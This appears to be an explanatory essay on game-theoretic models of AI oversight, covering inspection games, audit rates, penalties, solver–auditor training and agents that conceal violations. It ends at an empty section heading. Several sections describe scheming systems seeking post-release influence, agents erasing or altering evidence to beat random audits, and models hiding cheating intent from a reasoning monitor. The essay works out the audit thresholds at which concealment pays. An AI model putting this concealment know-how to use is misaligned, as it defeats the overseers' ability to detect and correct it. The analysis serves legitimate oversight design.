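# AI Oversight as a Game: Equilibria, Invariants and the Limits of Supervising More Capable Systems

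## What does it mean to treat AI oversight as a game?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it when something is wrong. The overseer may be a person, an institution or another AI system. For example, an engineer might review a model's code before it goes into a product, or a regulator might require test results before a product goes on sale. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others do. Oversight is such a situation whenever the checking and the behavior being checked each respond to the other.

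The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry distinguishes games from other decisions by comparing kicking a rock with kicking a person. Someone kicking a rock down a hill need only consider mass, slope and friction, but someone kicking a person has to plan for the possibility that the person may dodge or kick back. Much software testing is like kicking the rock, because a bug stays where it is when the tester changes the schedule. Testing an AI system is closer to kicking the person if developers have trained the system against earlier versions of the same test.

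### Players, moves and information

To specify a game, an analyst lists the players, the strategies open to each, what each knows when it acts, and the payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation that could arise in the game. Six kinds of player recur in models of oversight.

| Player | Can do | Knows | Payoff rises with |
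|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | train, test, release; publish or withhold results | its own tests, little of its rivals' | revenue and reputation |
| User | adopt the system; trust or check its output | the output, little of how it arose | useful work for little checking |
| Regulator | set rules, inspect, fine | what companies disclose and inspectors find | less public harm at bearable cost |
| Human overseer | approve, block, correct | outputs and some records | sound work for little review time |
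| AI system | do the task, cut corners, ask, abstain | the task, sometimes how the checks work | whatever its training reinforces |
| AI auditor | flag or pass another system's work | that work, often more of it than a person could read | correct flags, less the cost of auditing |

Most models keep only two or three of these. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and a human chooses at the same time whether to oversee. *Trust or Check?* (2026) is a repeated game between users and the companies that make AI systems. In that model, if users trust fully and stop checking, companies can shift growing risks onto them. A single company can also fill several rows of the table, since a developer usually employs the human overseers and trains the auditor.

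### What a payoff means for a trained system

A neural network's payoff is harder to picture than a company's, which can be thought of as profit, but game theory has a minimal definition of utility that can apply to both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists since the economist Paul Samuelson redefined the term in 1938 have taken an agent's utility to be whatever its behaviour consistently makes more probable. "Choosing" an action then just means taking it when an alternative was available. A bee or a firm can therefore be a player, with no assumption about its inner life.

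*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI. It defines incentives operationally, calling a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally increases the probability of that behaviour. This definition can apply even if the model has no information about being scored. Suppose a model guesses the answer to a hard question correctly 30 per cent of the time. If training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so training makes guessing more common. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so training makes guessing less common.

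Those points are training tools and can differ from what the people in charge value. In one toy example, Agarwal and colleagues assign human values to five outcomes: 1.0 for a correct answer that the auditor lets pass, 0.5 for a wrong answer that it catches, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a correct answer that it wrongly flags, and −1.0 for an error that it misses. The designer then looks for training rewards for the answering model and the auditor that lead them to behave in ways that score well on the human's scale.

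A stronger reading treats the system as a planner that predicts what its actions will lead to, including how the overseer will react, and acts on that prediction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes several such systems by what they pursue. A reward-seeker picks actions that it expects to score well in training, while a schemer wants influence after release to serve some further goal. Both may behave identically through most of training. Developers can sometimes distinguish a reward-seeker from a system that wants to keep its influence by credibly offering high reward for a harmful act. The reward-seeker accepts, while the other system declines because it expects developers to train away the tendency to accept. The follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically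 different outcomes in deployment. An analyst who relies on the operational reading alone therefore learns which behaviour training encourages, but little about situations that training never covered.

Even within training, payoffs are an imperfect guide to how a model will behave. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them. Whether real systems fit the stronger reading is an empirical question. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the flattery and deception seen in current models "arguably evidence of strategic behaviour".

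### Best responses and equilibria

In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, have each tested a new model for dangerous behaviour. Each must decide whether to publish its results without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

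When both developers publish, customers can compare the products and buy with confidence. When only one publishes, its rival can use the published failures in advertising against it. When neither publishes, both sell to wary customers.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B publishes, A's best response is to publish, which gets A 4 rather than 3. If B withholds, A's best response is to withhold, which gets A 2 rather than 0. The same is true for B when the roles are swapped. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Here, it is an equilibrium for both to publish, and also for both to withhold.

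In a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, the developers randomise. If B publishes with probability *q*, A expects 4*q* from publishing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = *q* + 2 from withholding. The two are equal when *q* = 2/3. If each developer publishes with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing alone, and each earns about 2.67 on average. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. The theorem does not establish how many equilibria a game has or whether anyone would want them.

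That gap matters for safety claims. Suppose the public is safe only if both developers publish. The game then has an equilibrium in which the public is safe, even if neither developer ever publishes anything, but not every equilibrium is safe. Nash's upper and lower values, which are a player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs, express this difference. For each developer here, they are 4 and 2.

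There is also some reason to expect the worse outcome, in which both developers withhold. A gains by publishing only if it thinks the chance that B will publish is above 2/3, so a developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and treats the odds as even, withholds. Game theorists call this outcome risk-dominant because withholding is the better choice under that kind of doubt. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists a known hazard of training several AI systems together, which is that noisy, independent learners settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another gives everyone a higher payoff. A designer who wants the stronger safety claim has to change the game, for example by imposing a fine of 3 for withholding. This would cut A's payoff from withholding to 0 if B publishes and −1 if B does not. Publishing would then be A's best response to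 anything B did, and both publishing would be the only equilibrium.

Another way out is for one player to commit, which means fixing a strategy first in a way the others can see and rely on. If A publishes irrevocably and in plain view, B earns 4 by publishing and 3 by withholding, so B publishes too. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the strategy that serves it best, given that the follower will respond in its own interest. The standard illustration is the story of Cortez, who burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers, and the Aztecs watching, would know retreat was impossible. If B could not see A's decision, or A could quietly reverse it, the developers would face the original game again. UK AISI suggests that AI systems may be better than people at making credible commitments, since they could share some of their code or written reasoning,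 and asks whether the usual equilibrium concepts suit such players.

In a zero-sum game one player gains exactly what the other loses. The encyclopedia's river-crossing example closely resembles oversight on a small scale. A fugitive must cross by one of three bridges while a hunter waits, unseen, at one of them. The first bridge is safe, the second carries a 10 per cent risk of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20 per cent risk from cobras. If the hunter always waits at the first bridge, the fugitive takes the second and survives 90 per cent of the time. The hunter does better by choosing at random, with probabilities of 40.5 per cent for the first bridge, 33.9 for the second and 25.6 for the third. The fugitive's chance of survival is then about 59.5 per cent at every bridge (0.595 at the first, 0.9 × 0.661 at the second and 0.8 × 0.744 at the third). In equilibrium the fugitive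 also chooses at random, with probabilities of roughly 30, 33 and 37 per cent, and so uses the most dangerous bridge most often, because the hunter watches it least.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, so an analyst who finds one knows the value of them all. Some training methods exploit this. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which two versions of a model compete for raters' preference. In the simplest of these games, the equilibrium model wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. This guarantee concerns only what raters prefer, including any mistakes in their judgment. Most oversight is also not zero-sum, since a serious accident can hurt the developer, the user and the regulator together.

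### Acting for someone who cannot see everything

AI oversight resembles the principal–agent problem, which economists studied long before AI systems could act on anyone's behalf. In this problem, one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) but cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Shareholders and managers are the standard example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the classic accounts of the problem to AI agents. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of delegation into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and the residual loss that remains after both. Bengt Holmström's 1979 work on hidden action covers cases where the principal sees the results but not the agent's conduct. For example, a manager may see that a purchasing agent placed forty orders but not how it chose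 the sellers. Giving the agent wider powers saves review time but raises the residual loss, because more can go wrong without review.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes hidden action from hidden information and non-verifiability. With hidden information, the principal cannot fully judge the agent's abilities or character before handing over the work. With non-verifiability, both parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court or regulator. Even when a human principal and agent have identical aims, problems can arise if one of them lacks information. LaCroix argues that AI adds another source of problems, because nobody can write down an objective completely and correctly. LaCroix also argues that developers, users, regulators and people affected by a system are often principals with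 conflicting wishes, which means a system can serve its developer faithfully while serving its users badly.

The economic models need changes before they fit AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes that they usually assume the principal knows how the agent's aims differ from its own, which is unrealistic when the agent is a trained network. The principal may not even know which actions the agent can take. For that situation, UK AISI cites the economist Gabriel Carroll's result that the optimal contract pays the agent a fixed share of the output, provided that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the principal. That condition may not hold for a capable AI system. Unlike an employer, a developer can also change the agent's preferences by retraining it, which may give a system that plans a reason to hide whatever retraining would remove.

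In ordinary delegation, the agent usually has more time or better information than the principal. An AI system may also be better at the task itself. The capability gap is how far the overseen system exceeds its overseer in the abilities that matter for the task. This gap varies by task. For example, a programmer may be able to judge a model's short script but not its proof about the security of a cipher. A wide gap weakens even an overseer who sees everything, because the overseer can see an action without understanding its consequences.

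### Three senses of "invariant"

An overseer who cannot predict a system's behaviour may still want to know what holds however the system behaves. "Invariant" refers to three such statements, which rest on different assumptions.

An invariant across equilibria is a statement that is true in every equilibrium of a game. In the publication game, each developer earns at least 2 in all three equilibria, so this minimum is an invariant, but "both publish" is not. An invariant may not hold when players are out of equilibrium.

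An invariant across the AI's strategies holds whatever the system does, whether or not play is in equilibrium. The hunter's mix, for example, keeps the fugitive's chance of survival at about 59.5 per cent whichever bridge the fugitive picks. An average success rate gives much weaker protection. UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats a method's rare failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced system might control where they occur. One bad action in a thousand, a modest problem if it occurs at random, becomes a grave one if the system saves it for the task where it does the most damage.

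An invariant over time stays true while the players are still learning. Suppose both developers publish with probability above 2/3. Each then gains by publishing more often, so gradual steps toward higher payoff never take either below 2/3. If both start below 2/3, each gains by publishing less often, so they stay below it. Equilibrium analysis alone does not provide such guarantees. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a learner faces a fixed problem only while the other players keep their strategies fixed, and Agarwal and colleagues find that learning does not, in general, converge to the single mixed equilibrium of their game between an answering model and its auditor.

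An invariant is a property of a given game that stays true as strategies vary, while a limit is something no method of a given kind can establish or achieve, however well someone designs the game.

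## How often does an overseer check, and how much misconduct remains?

The inspection game is the standard model of oversight when checking takes resources and the overseen party gains from misconduct if nobody checks. Game theorists first used it for arms control. In a version that Melvin Dresher published in 1962, an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods and must decide when to use them to catch a violation. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the game's later use in other fields where inspection is mandatory. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to two AI models, a solver that answers a question and an auditor that decides whether to send the answer for a fuller check.

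### The two margins

In this game, the solver gives either an aligned answer or a misaligned one, such as an answer that is persuasive but wrong. Agarwal and colleagues assume that misaligned answers give the solver an extra payoff, since ordinary training often rewards guessing. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | solver's extra payoff from a misaligned answer | 1 |
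| r_A − r_M | solver's loss when an audit finds a misaligned answer (the penalty gap) | 5 |
| r_catch | auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer | 4 |
| r_audit | auditor's cost for any audit | 1 |
| r_fp | auditor's further cost if the answer was aligned after all | 1 |

An aligned answer earns the solver r_A whether or not an audit follows. A misaligned answer earns r_A + Ω without an audit and r_M + Ω with one. If the auditor checks a share p_audit of answers, switching from misaligned to aligned answers therefore changes the solver's average payoff by

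p_audit × (r_A − r_M) − Ω.

This is the solver's deterrence margin. When it is positive, honest work has the higher expected payoff. With the numbers above, the margin is 5 × p_audit − 1, which is positive if the share of answers the auditor checks exceeds 20 per cent, the deterrence threshold.

The auditor earns nothing by staying idle. If a share p_align of answers is aligned, an audit earns r_catch with probability 1 − p_align, loses r_fp with probability p_align, and costs r_audit either way. The average gain from an audit is

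r_catch − r_audit − p_align × (r_catch + r_fp).

With these numbers, the auditor's margin is 3 − 5 × p_align, so auditing benefits the auditor only when fewer than 60 per cent of answers are aligned.

No pair of fixed habits can be an equilibrium. If the solver always misbehaves and the auditor never checks, the auditor gains 3 per answer by starting to check. Once the auditor always checks, the solver gains 4 by behaving. Once the solver always behaves, the auditor saves 2 by no longer checking, and the solver then gains 1 by misbehaving again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with both margins at zero:

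p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 3/5

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 1/5

Out of 100 answers, 60 are aligned and 40 are misaligned. The auditor checks 20 per cent at random, so it catches 8 of the misaligned answers and misses 32.

An audit can also reach the wrong verdict. Suppose an audit flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, and that 10 per cent of the solver's honest attempts come out wrong and 10 per cent of its careless ones come out right. In the extended model of Agarwal and colleagues, these errors multiply the effect of the penalty gap by (1 − 2 × 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.56, which raises the deterrence threshold from 20 to about 36 per cent. An overseer with unreliable verdicts must therefore check more often or impose larger penalties.

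### The paradox of penalties

If the developer raises the penalty gap from 5 to 10, the equilibrium audit rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, while the aligned share stays at 60 per cent. The auditor then misses 36 misaligned answers for every 100 answers the model gives, up from 32.

This contradicts the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account, in which offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the size of the punishment. Becker is right if the chance of detection stays fixed. If the auditor kept checking 20 per cent of answers, a misaligned answer would gain the solver 1 and lose it 2 on average, so misconduct would stop. But each audit would then lower the auditor's payoff by 2 and catch nothing, so the auditor would check less often until misconduct became worthwhile again.

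The political scientist George Tsebelis made this objection in 1989, and it became known as the paradox of penalties. It arises because, in a mixed equilibrium, the solver's rate of misconduct has to leave the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, so it depends on the auditor's payoffs. The audit rate likewise has to leave the solver indifferent, so it depends on the solver's payoffs.

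| Change to the starting game | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and missed, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 32 |
| Penalty gap rises from 5 to 10 | 60% | 10% | 36 |
| Catch reward rises from 4 to 9 | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| Audit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 70% | 20% | 24 |

The table suggests that a developer who wants less misconduct should make auditing cheaper or increase the reward for catching misconduct. In 1974, Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcers enough to make collusion with offenders irrational. Rewards for catches have diminishing returns, however. Raising the aligned share to 95 per cent would take a catch reward of 39, almost ten times the original. The auditor also needs some misconduct to remain, since it earns nothing from a solver that always behaves.

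Large rewards cause a further problem if verdicts are unreliable. With the error rates given earlier, an audit would condemn 17 per cent of answers from a solver that always tried to behave. If the reward for each condemnation were more than about 10.8, the auditor would still gain by auditing all of that solver's answers. Agarwal and colleagues show that the game can then have an equilibrium in which the solver always behaves and the auditor always audits. They consider this equilibrium undesirable when audits are expensive.

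The paradox also assumes that the penalty does not affect the auditor's payoff. If the auditor kept the fines, a higher fine would act like a higher catch reward and reduce misconduct.

### Committing to an audit rate

An overseer can avoid the paradox by fixing the audit rate in advance. Suppose the developer commits to checking 21 per cent of answers, and the solver's training reflects that rate. The solver gains 1 from a misaligned answer but loses 1.05 on average, so its best response is to behave every time. One extra audit per 100 answers eliminates 40 misaligned ones. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Michael Maschler introduced it to inspection games in the 1960s.

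Commitment is hard to sustain because auditing looks wasteful when it works. Every audit finds an aligned answer, so a manager under pressure to cut costs can point to months without a catch. If the manager cuts the rate to 15 per cent and the solver's training continues, misconduct will again earn the solver more reward than aligned answers. The rate also has to allow for uncertainty about Ω, which nobody can determine by inspecting a trained network. If Ω were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 40 per cent, and checking 21 per cent of answers would not deter the solver.

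Someone who is harmed by misconduct should set the audit rate. An auditor with the payoffs in the first table would lose 0.42 per answer by committing to a rate of 21 per cent. It would earn almost 0.6 per answer by committing to just under 20 per cent, because the solver would then misbehave every time and the auditor would gain from the catches.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a training protocol in which the auditor controls only part of the audit rate. Every answer the auditor flags as suspicious goes to a judge, which could be a human or a procedure that uses more resources. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability, and the random draw is made only after the solver and auditor have acted. If the judge is reliable and the penalty gap is 5, a random review rate slightly above 20 per cent deters the solver even if the auditor never flags anything. At a review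 rate of 5 per cent, deterring the solver without the auditor's help would require a penalty gap above 20. Random review also exposes an auditor that fails to flag errors. Agarwal and colleagues compare it to a method that David Rahman analysed in 2012, in which an employer keeps a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for the monitor to find.

Timing adds another difficulty when the overseer has a fixed number of audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's game to an inspectee that can violate the rules several times and sees each inspection as it happens. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for three periods, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from an undetected violation. The inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. If the inspector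 commits to this schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules until it sees the inspection. Half the time, the inspection comes before the last period, and the inspectee can then violate the rules without risk.

The schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, so an inspector who cannot know how many violations have already succeeded can still follow it. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it.

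When enforcement can also repair the harm, an enforcer may prefer to let the offender move first and then adjust its effort to the violations that occur, rather than commit in advance. Leshem and Tabbach study such cases in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*. Code review is partly like this, because a reviewer who finds a bug before release can have it fixed. Waiting is less useful when the action is irreversible, such as sending money to a fraudster.

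### What people do in inspection games

Laboratory experiments with people only partly support the game's predictions. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design to test whether harsher punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reported two experiments with 196 people in total. Participants earned money in a quiz and took fixed roles for 30 rounds. Half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other.

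In the mixed equilibrium, theft occurs half the time under both punishments, because the inspectors' payoffs never change, and inspections fall from 83 to 20 per cent when the punishment rises. In both experiments, the harsher punishment reduced inspections by less than predicted. It also reduced theft, contrary to the model. The pattern was the same whichever punishment came first. Rauhut and Junker explain the results with simulated players that make errors in learning and in choosing, and conclude that punishment deters people because they do not reason as the equilibrium requires.

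Other experiments varied the incentives on each side. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for following it, and found that fines deterred violations. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied inspectors' rewards, which should affect only potential offenders' behaviour if both sides reason strategically. Agarwal and colleagues read this literature as showing that harsher penalties do reduce inspection, but that offenders respond to them more than the equilibrium predicts.

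*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 people that casts doubt on the claim that penalties and inspections substitute for each other at all. In each group of three, one player could take 1,500 points meant for a charity. The other two, or a computer, set a sanction between 100 and 1,900 points and a chance of detection between 25 and 85 per cent, with better detection costing more. Enforcers paired higher sanctions with more detection when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it at random.

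The potential takers saw the sanction but not the chance of detection, and on average they expected about the same chance whatever the sanction. At the top sanction, a purely selfish player does better not to take the money once the chance of detection exceeds about 44 per cent. Enforcers who paid for more detection than this got little extra deterrence, because the takers did not know about it. A commitment to audit likewise deters little if the other side cannot observe it. A model in training can learn the audit rate from the penalties it receives, but a regulated company may need a public announcement and a record of past inspections.

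### Training a solver and an auditor together

The solver–auditor game has also been tested with AI models. Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with about seven billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. The solver wrote a Python program for each problem or abstained. The auditor saw the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Hidden tests then determined whether the program was correct.

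Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained against a frozen auditor, then the auditor trained against the frozen solver. Before each round, a controller picked one of eight reward tables with different penalties for errors, misses and false alarms. It favoured tables that had recently led to good scores on the human's scale of values, in which a missed error is the worst outcome. Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with a fixed table with rewards of only 0 or 1, a fixed table with the default rewards, and training the solver alone.

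| Method | Wrong attempts as a share of all samples, after training |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 0.608 |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.598 |
| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

The share had been 61.9% before training, so only the changing rewards made much difference. On 400 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards made wrong attempts on 56.75% of tasks, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed 0-or-1 rewards.

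Much of this improvement came from abstaining. The solver was more reliable when it answered, but on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with 0-or-1 rewards, and it scored worse on the human's scale. It mostly skipped problems it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed on 99 per cent of those it would have skipped, compared with 85 per cent of all problems. Training a solver to abstain selectively is harder than training it to abstain in general. When they trained a solver alone with a small reward for abstaining, it learned to abstain on 97.5 per cent of the validation problems.

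Oversight collapsed in the run with default rewards, where the auditor was abstaining 99.7 per cent of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which made catches rarer. That fits the auditor's margin in the inspection game, but it may not be the whole explanation, because about 60 per cent of samples on held-out problems were still wrong attempts. The default rewards also included a 2-point penalty for an invalid test but none for staying silent about a wrong program. An auditor that struggled to write valid tests would therefore have had reason to abstain even with many errors left to find.

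The evidence that adapting the rewards caused the improvement is limited. Each method had one training run from one random seed, so chance could account for part of the difference. The controller also used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times and ended with nearly the same value estimate for each. Switching between tables at random might therefore have worked just as well, but none of the comparison runs tested this. Programming is also an unusually easy setting because hidden tests can show whether an answer is right. In a task such as legal advice, the rewards would have to depend on a fallible judge.

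### Where to send scarce audits

An overseer responsible for many systems has to divide its audits among them. Suppose each system has the payoffs in the first table and a reviewer can audit one system per round. With four systems, the reviewer can audit each with probability 25 per cent, which is above the deterrence threshold, so all four behave. With six, an even split gives each a probability of about 17 per cent, which deters none of them. The reviewer would do better to audit four at 25 per cent and leave the other two unchecked, or to raise the penalty gap above 6 so that 17 per cent is enough to deter all six. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies the two-agent version of this problem over repeated rounds, with a principal that can inspect at most one agent at a time and wants to minimise violations.

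An overseer can also use past conduct to decide how often to audit someone. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a scheme that moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether inspections had found them compliant. In theory, the threat of being moved to the stricter group can keep people compliant even when inspections are rare. In the experiment, compliance responded to the rules less sharply than predicted.

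Targets may also differ in how much damage a failure would do. Stackelberg security games model this case. A defender commits to a random pattern of protection, and an attacker observes the probabilities and strikes one target. Suppose one reviewer must cover two uses of an AI system in a zero-sum game. An undetected failure does 10 units of harm in medicine and 5 in coding, and a failure does no harm if the reviewer is there to catch it. If the reviewer always covers medicine, the attacker strikes coding and gains 5. If the reviewer splits the time evenly, the attacker strikes medicine and gains 5 on average. The best policy is to cover medicine two-thirds of the time and coding one-third. The attacker then gains about 3.3 on average from striking either one.

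Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the US Federal Air Marshals Service have used such models to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three uses in AI: deciding which human ratings to recheck, dividing reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law before release, and choosing which model should handle which task. Rechecking ratings matters because earlier work found that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of preference data can noticeably change a model's outputs. The attacker can be a dishonest rater, a malicious user or a stand-in for the worst possible failure. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the audit probabilities. They consider this cautious, because a policy that works against such an attacker should also work against one who knows less.

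The proposal has not been tested on AI systems, and the payoffs would be hard to estimate. An airport can estimate the damage from an attack on a terminal, but a developer would have to estimate how much a particular set of corrupted ratings changes a model's behavior. The standard game also lets the attacker strike only one target, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause failures in medicine and coding at the same time.

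Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, address a related problem in which people report private information to claim a benefit and the overseer decides how often to audit each kind of claim. If several equilibria are possible, they judge a policy by the one worst for the overseer. In one of their examples, an honest low claim pays 1 and a false high claim pays 2, with a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes it. If the overseer audits a share *p* of high claims, lying pays 2 − 4*p* on average, which equals the honest payoff when *p* is 25 per cent. When the audit rate is slightly higher, everyone reports truthfully and the overseer's payoff is close to 1.875 per person. At exactly 25 per cent, people may lie without losing anything, and the overseer's worst-case payoff drops to 0.25. No audit rate is optimal, because from any rate above 25 per cent the overseer gains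 by moving closer to 25 per cent without reaching it.

An overseer who is unsure of the payoffs should audit well above such a threshold, because auditing slightly too little can remove deterrence altogether, while auditing slightly too much adds only a few audits. Das and colleagues also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave an overseer who commits to the best policy worse off. In this section's first example, doubling the penalty gap would let a committed developer reduce audits from 21 to 11 per cent, and the solver would still behave every time.

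## What if the AI can hide evidence or learn how it is checked?

A developer who commits to an audit rate can replace frequent audits with larger penalties, but only if the system cannot affect what an audit finds. A capable system might alter the records an auditor reads, or find out in advance which cases the auditor will check. In 1990, the economist Arun Malik modelled the first problem for human offenders who spend resources to avoid detection. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies his approach to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

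In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much effort to put into hiding a violation. The provider, the company that trains and runs the agent, commits in advance to a random audit rule. Because the provider also writes the training objective, it can set penalties far larger than a person could pay, but it still has to act on evidence that the agent may have altered.

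### The deterrence threshold

An agent may have several ways to commit and hide the same violation. For each one, the agent's net gain is its gain minus what it loses by concealing the violation. Dividing this net gain by the probability that an audit would still detect the violation gives a ratio. The deterrence threshold is the largest such ratio divided by the sanction. If the provider audits more often than this, the agent expects to lose from every version of the violation.

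Suppose a violation gains the agent 10 and the sanction is 100. Without concealment, an audit detects the violation 90 per cent of the time. The ratio of gain to detection probability is 10/0.9, or about 11.1, so auditing just over 11 per cent of cases deters the agent. Now suppose the agent can give up 4 of that gain to conceal the violation, which cuts detection to 30 per cent. The net gain falls to 6, but the ratio rises to 6/0.3 = 20, so deterrence now requires auditing just over 20 per cent of cases.

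If erasing all the evidence reduced the agent's payoff by 4, the agent would still net 6 from every violation. No audit rate would deter it, even with a sanction of a million. If erasure reduced the payoff by more than 10, the agent would lose by doing it, and the threshold would depend only on the other options. A provider can therefore restore deterrence by increasing this reduction, even if it cannot make erasure impossible.

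### More audits, fewer catches

The next table returns to the case where spending 4 cuts detection from 90 to 30 per cent.

| Audit rate | Payoff from open violation | Payoff from concealed violation | Best response | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 4.5 | violate openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | violate and conceal | 3% |
| 15% | −3.5 | 1.5 | violate and conceal | 4.5% |
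| 21% | −8.9 | −0.3 | behave | none to catch |

Doubling the audit rate from 5 to 10 per cent reduces the chance of catching the agent by a third, because hiding evidence becomes worthwhile for the agent once the rate passes about 6.7 per cent. The agent breaks the rules every time at both rates, but a manager who saw fewer catches might conclude that the extra audits were working. Gans and Holden prove that more auditing never reduces concealment by agents that keep breaking the rules. More auditing can also increase the harm these agents do to third parties, for example if they damage someone else's system while hiding evidence.

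Training can produce concealment without the agent planning it. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models training as a form of natural selection. If a monitor penalises the cheating it detects, the kinds of cheating it tends to miss earn more reward and become more common. Concealed cheating is rare at first, so the penalty may appear to work for some time. In the model, the time concealed cheating takes to overtake open cheating grows with the logarithm of the initial ratio between them, so it only doubles if open cheating starts out 10,000 times as common rather than 100 times. In other simulations of training, concealment that was very rare at first did not always spread before the run ended.

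Hochberg also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model detected cheating. After long training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed its intent to cheat.

### When rare audits are enough

According to Gans and Holden, rare random audits can deter every type of agent, whatever its gains and concealment costs, under three conditions:

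- Evidence of the violation survives concealment.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will follow.
- The provider can raise the sanction beyond the loss of the task's reward.

The last condition lets the provider audit less often. In the example with partial concealment, raising the sanction from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 20 to 2 per cent. But if the provider can do no more than take back the 10 points, even auditing every case won't deter the agent, which earns an average of 1 from an open violation and 3 from a concealed one, compared with 0 for behaving.

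A large nominal penalty may not change what the agent does, because a penalty matters only if it affects how the agent ranks its actions. Monitors also make mistakes, so a large fine will sometimes fall on honest work. Hochberg shows that a fine can remove concealed cheating on impossible tasks only if the monitor flags that cheating more often than it flags honest behaviour. In one of Hochberg's examples, the fine has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. A developer could not calculate that figure from the monitor's flags alone, because the flags do not show how much cheating the monitor misses.

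How far evidence can be trusted depends on who could have changed it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by the strongest tampering it can withstand. An agent's own account of its work gets the lowest grade. Logs that the provider controls rank next, since the agent can't change them but the provider can. Records that an outside witness can check for later changes rank higher, though someone could have fabricated them from the start. The highest grade goes to records from a protected computing environment that can prove which program produced them. Even these records may cover only part of what the agent did.

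### Learning about the audit in advance

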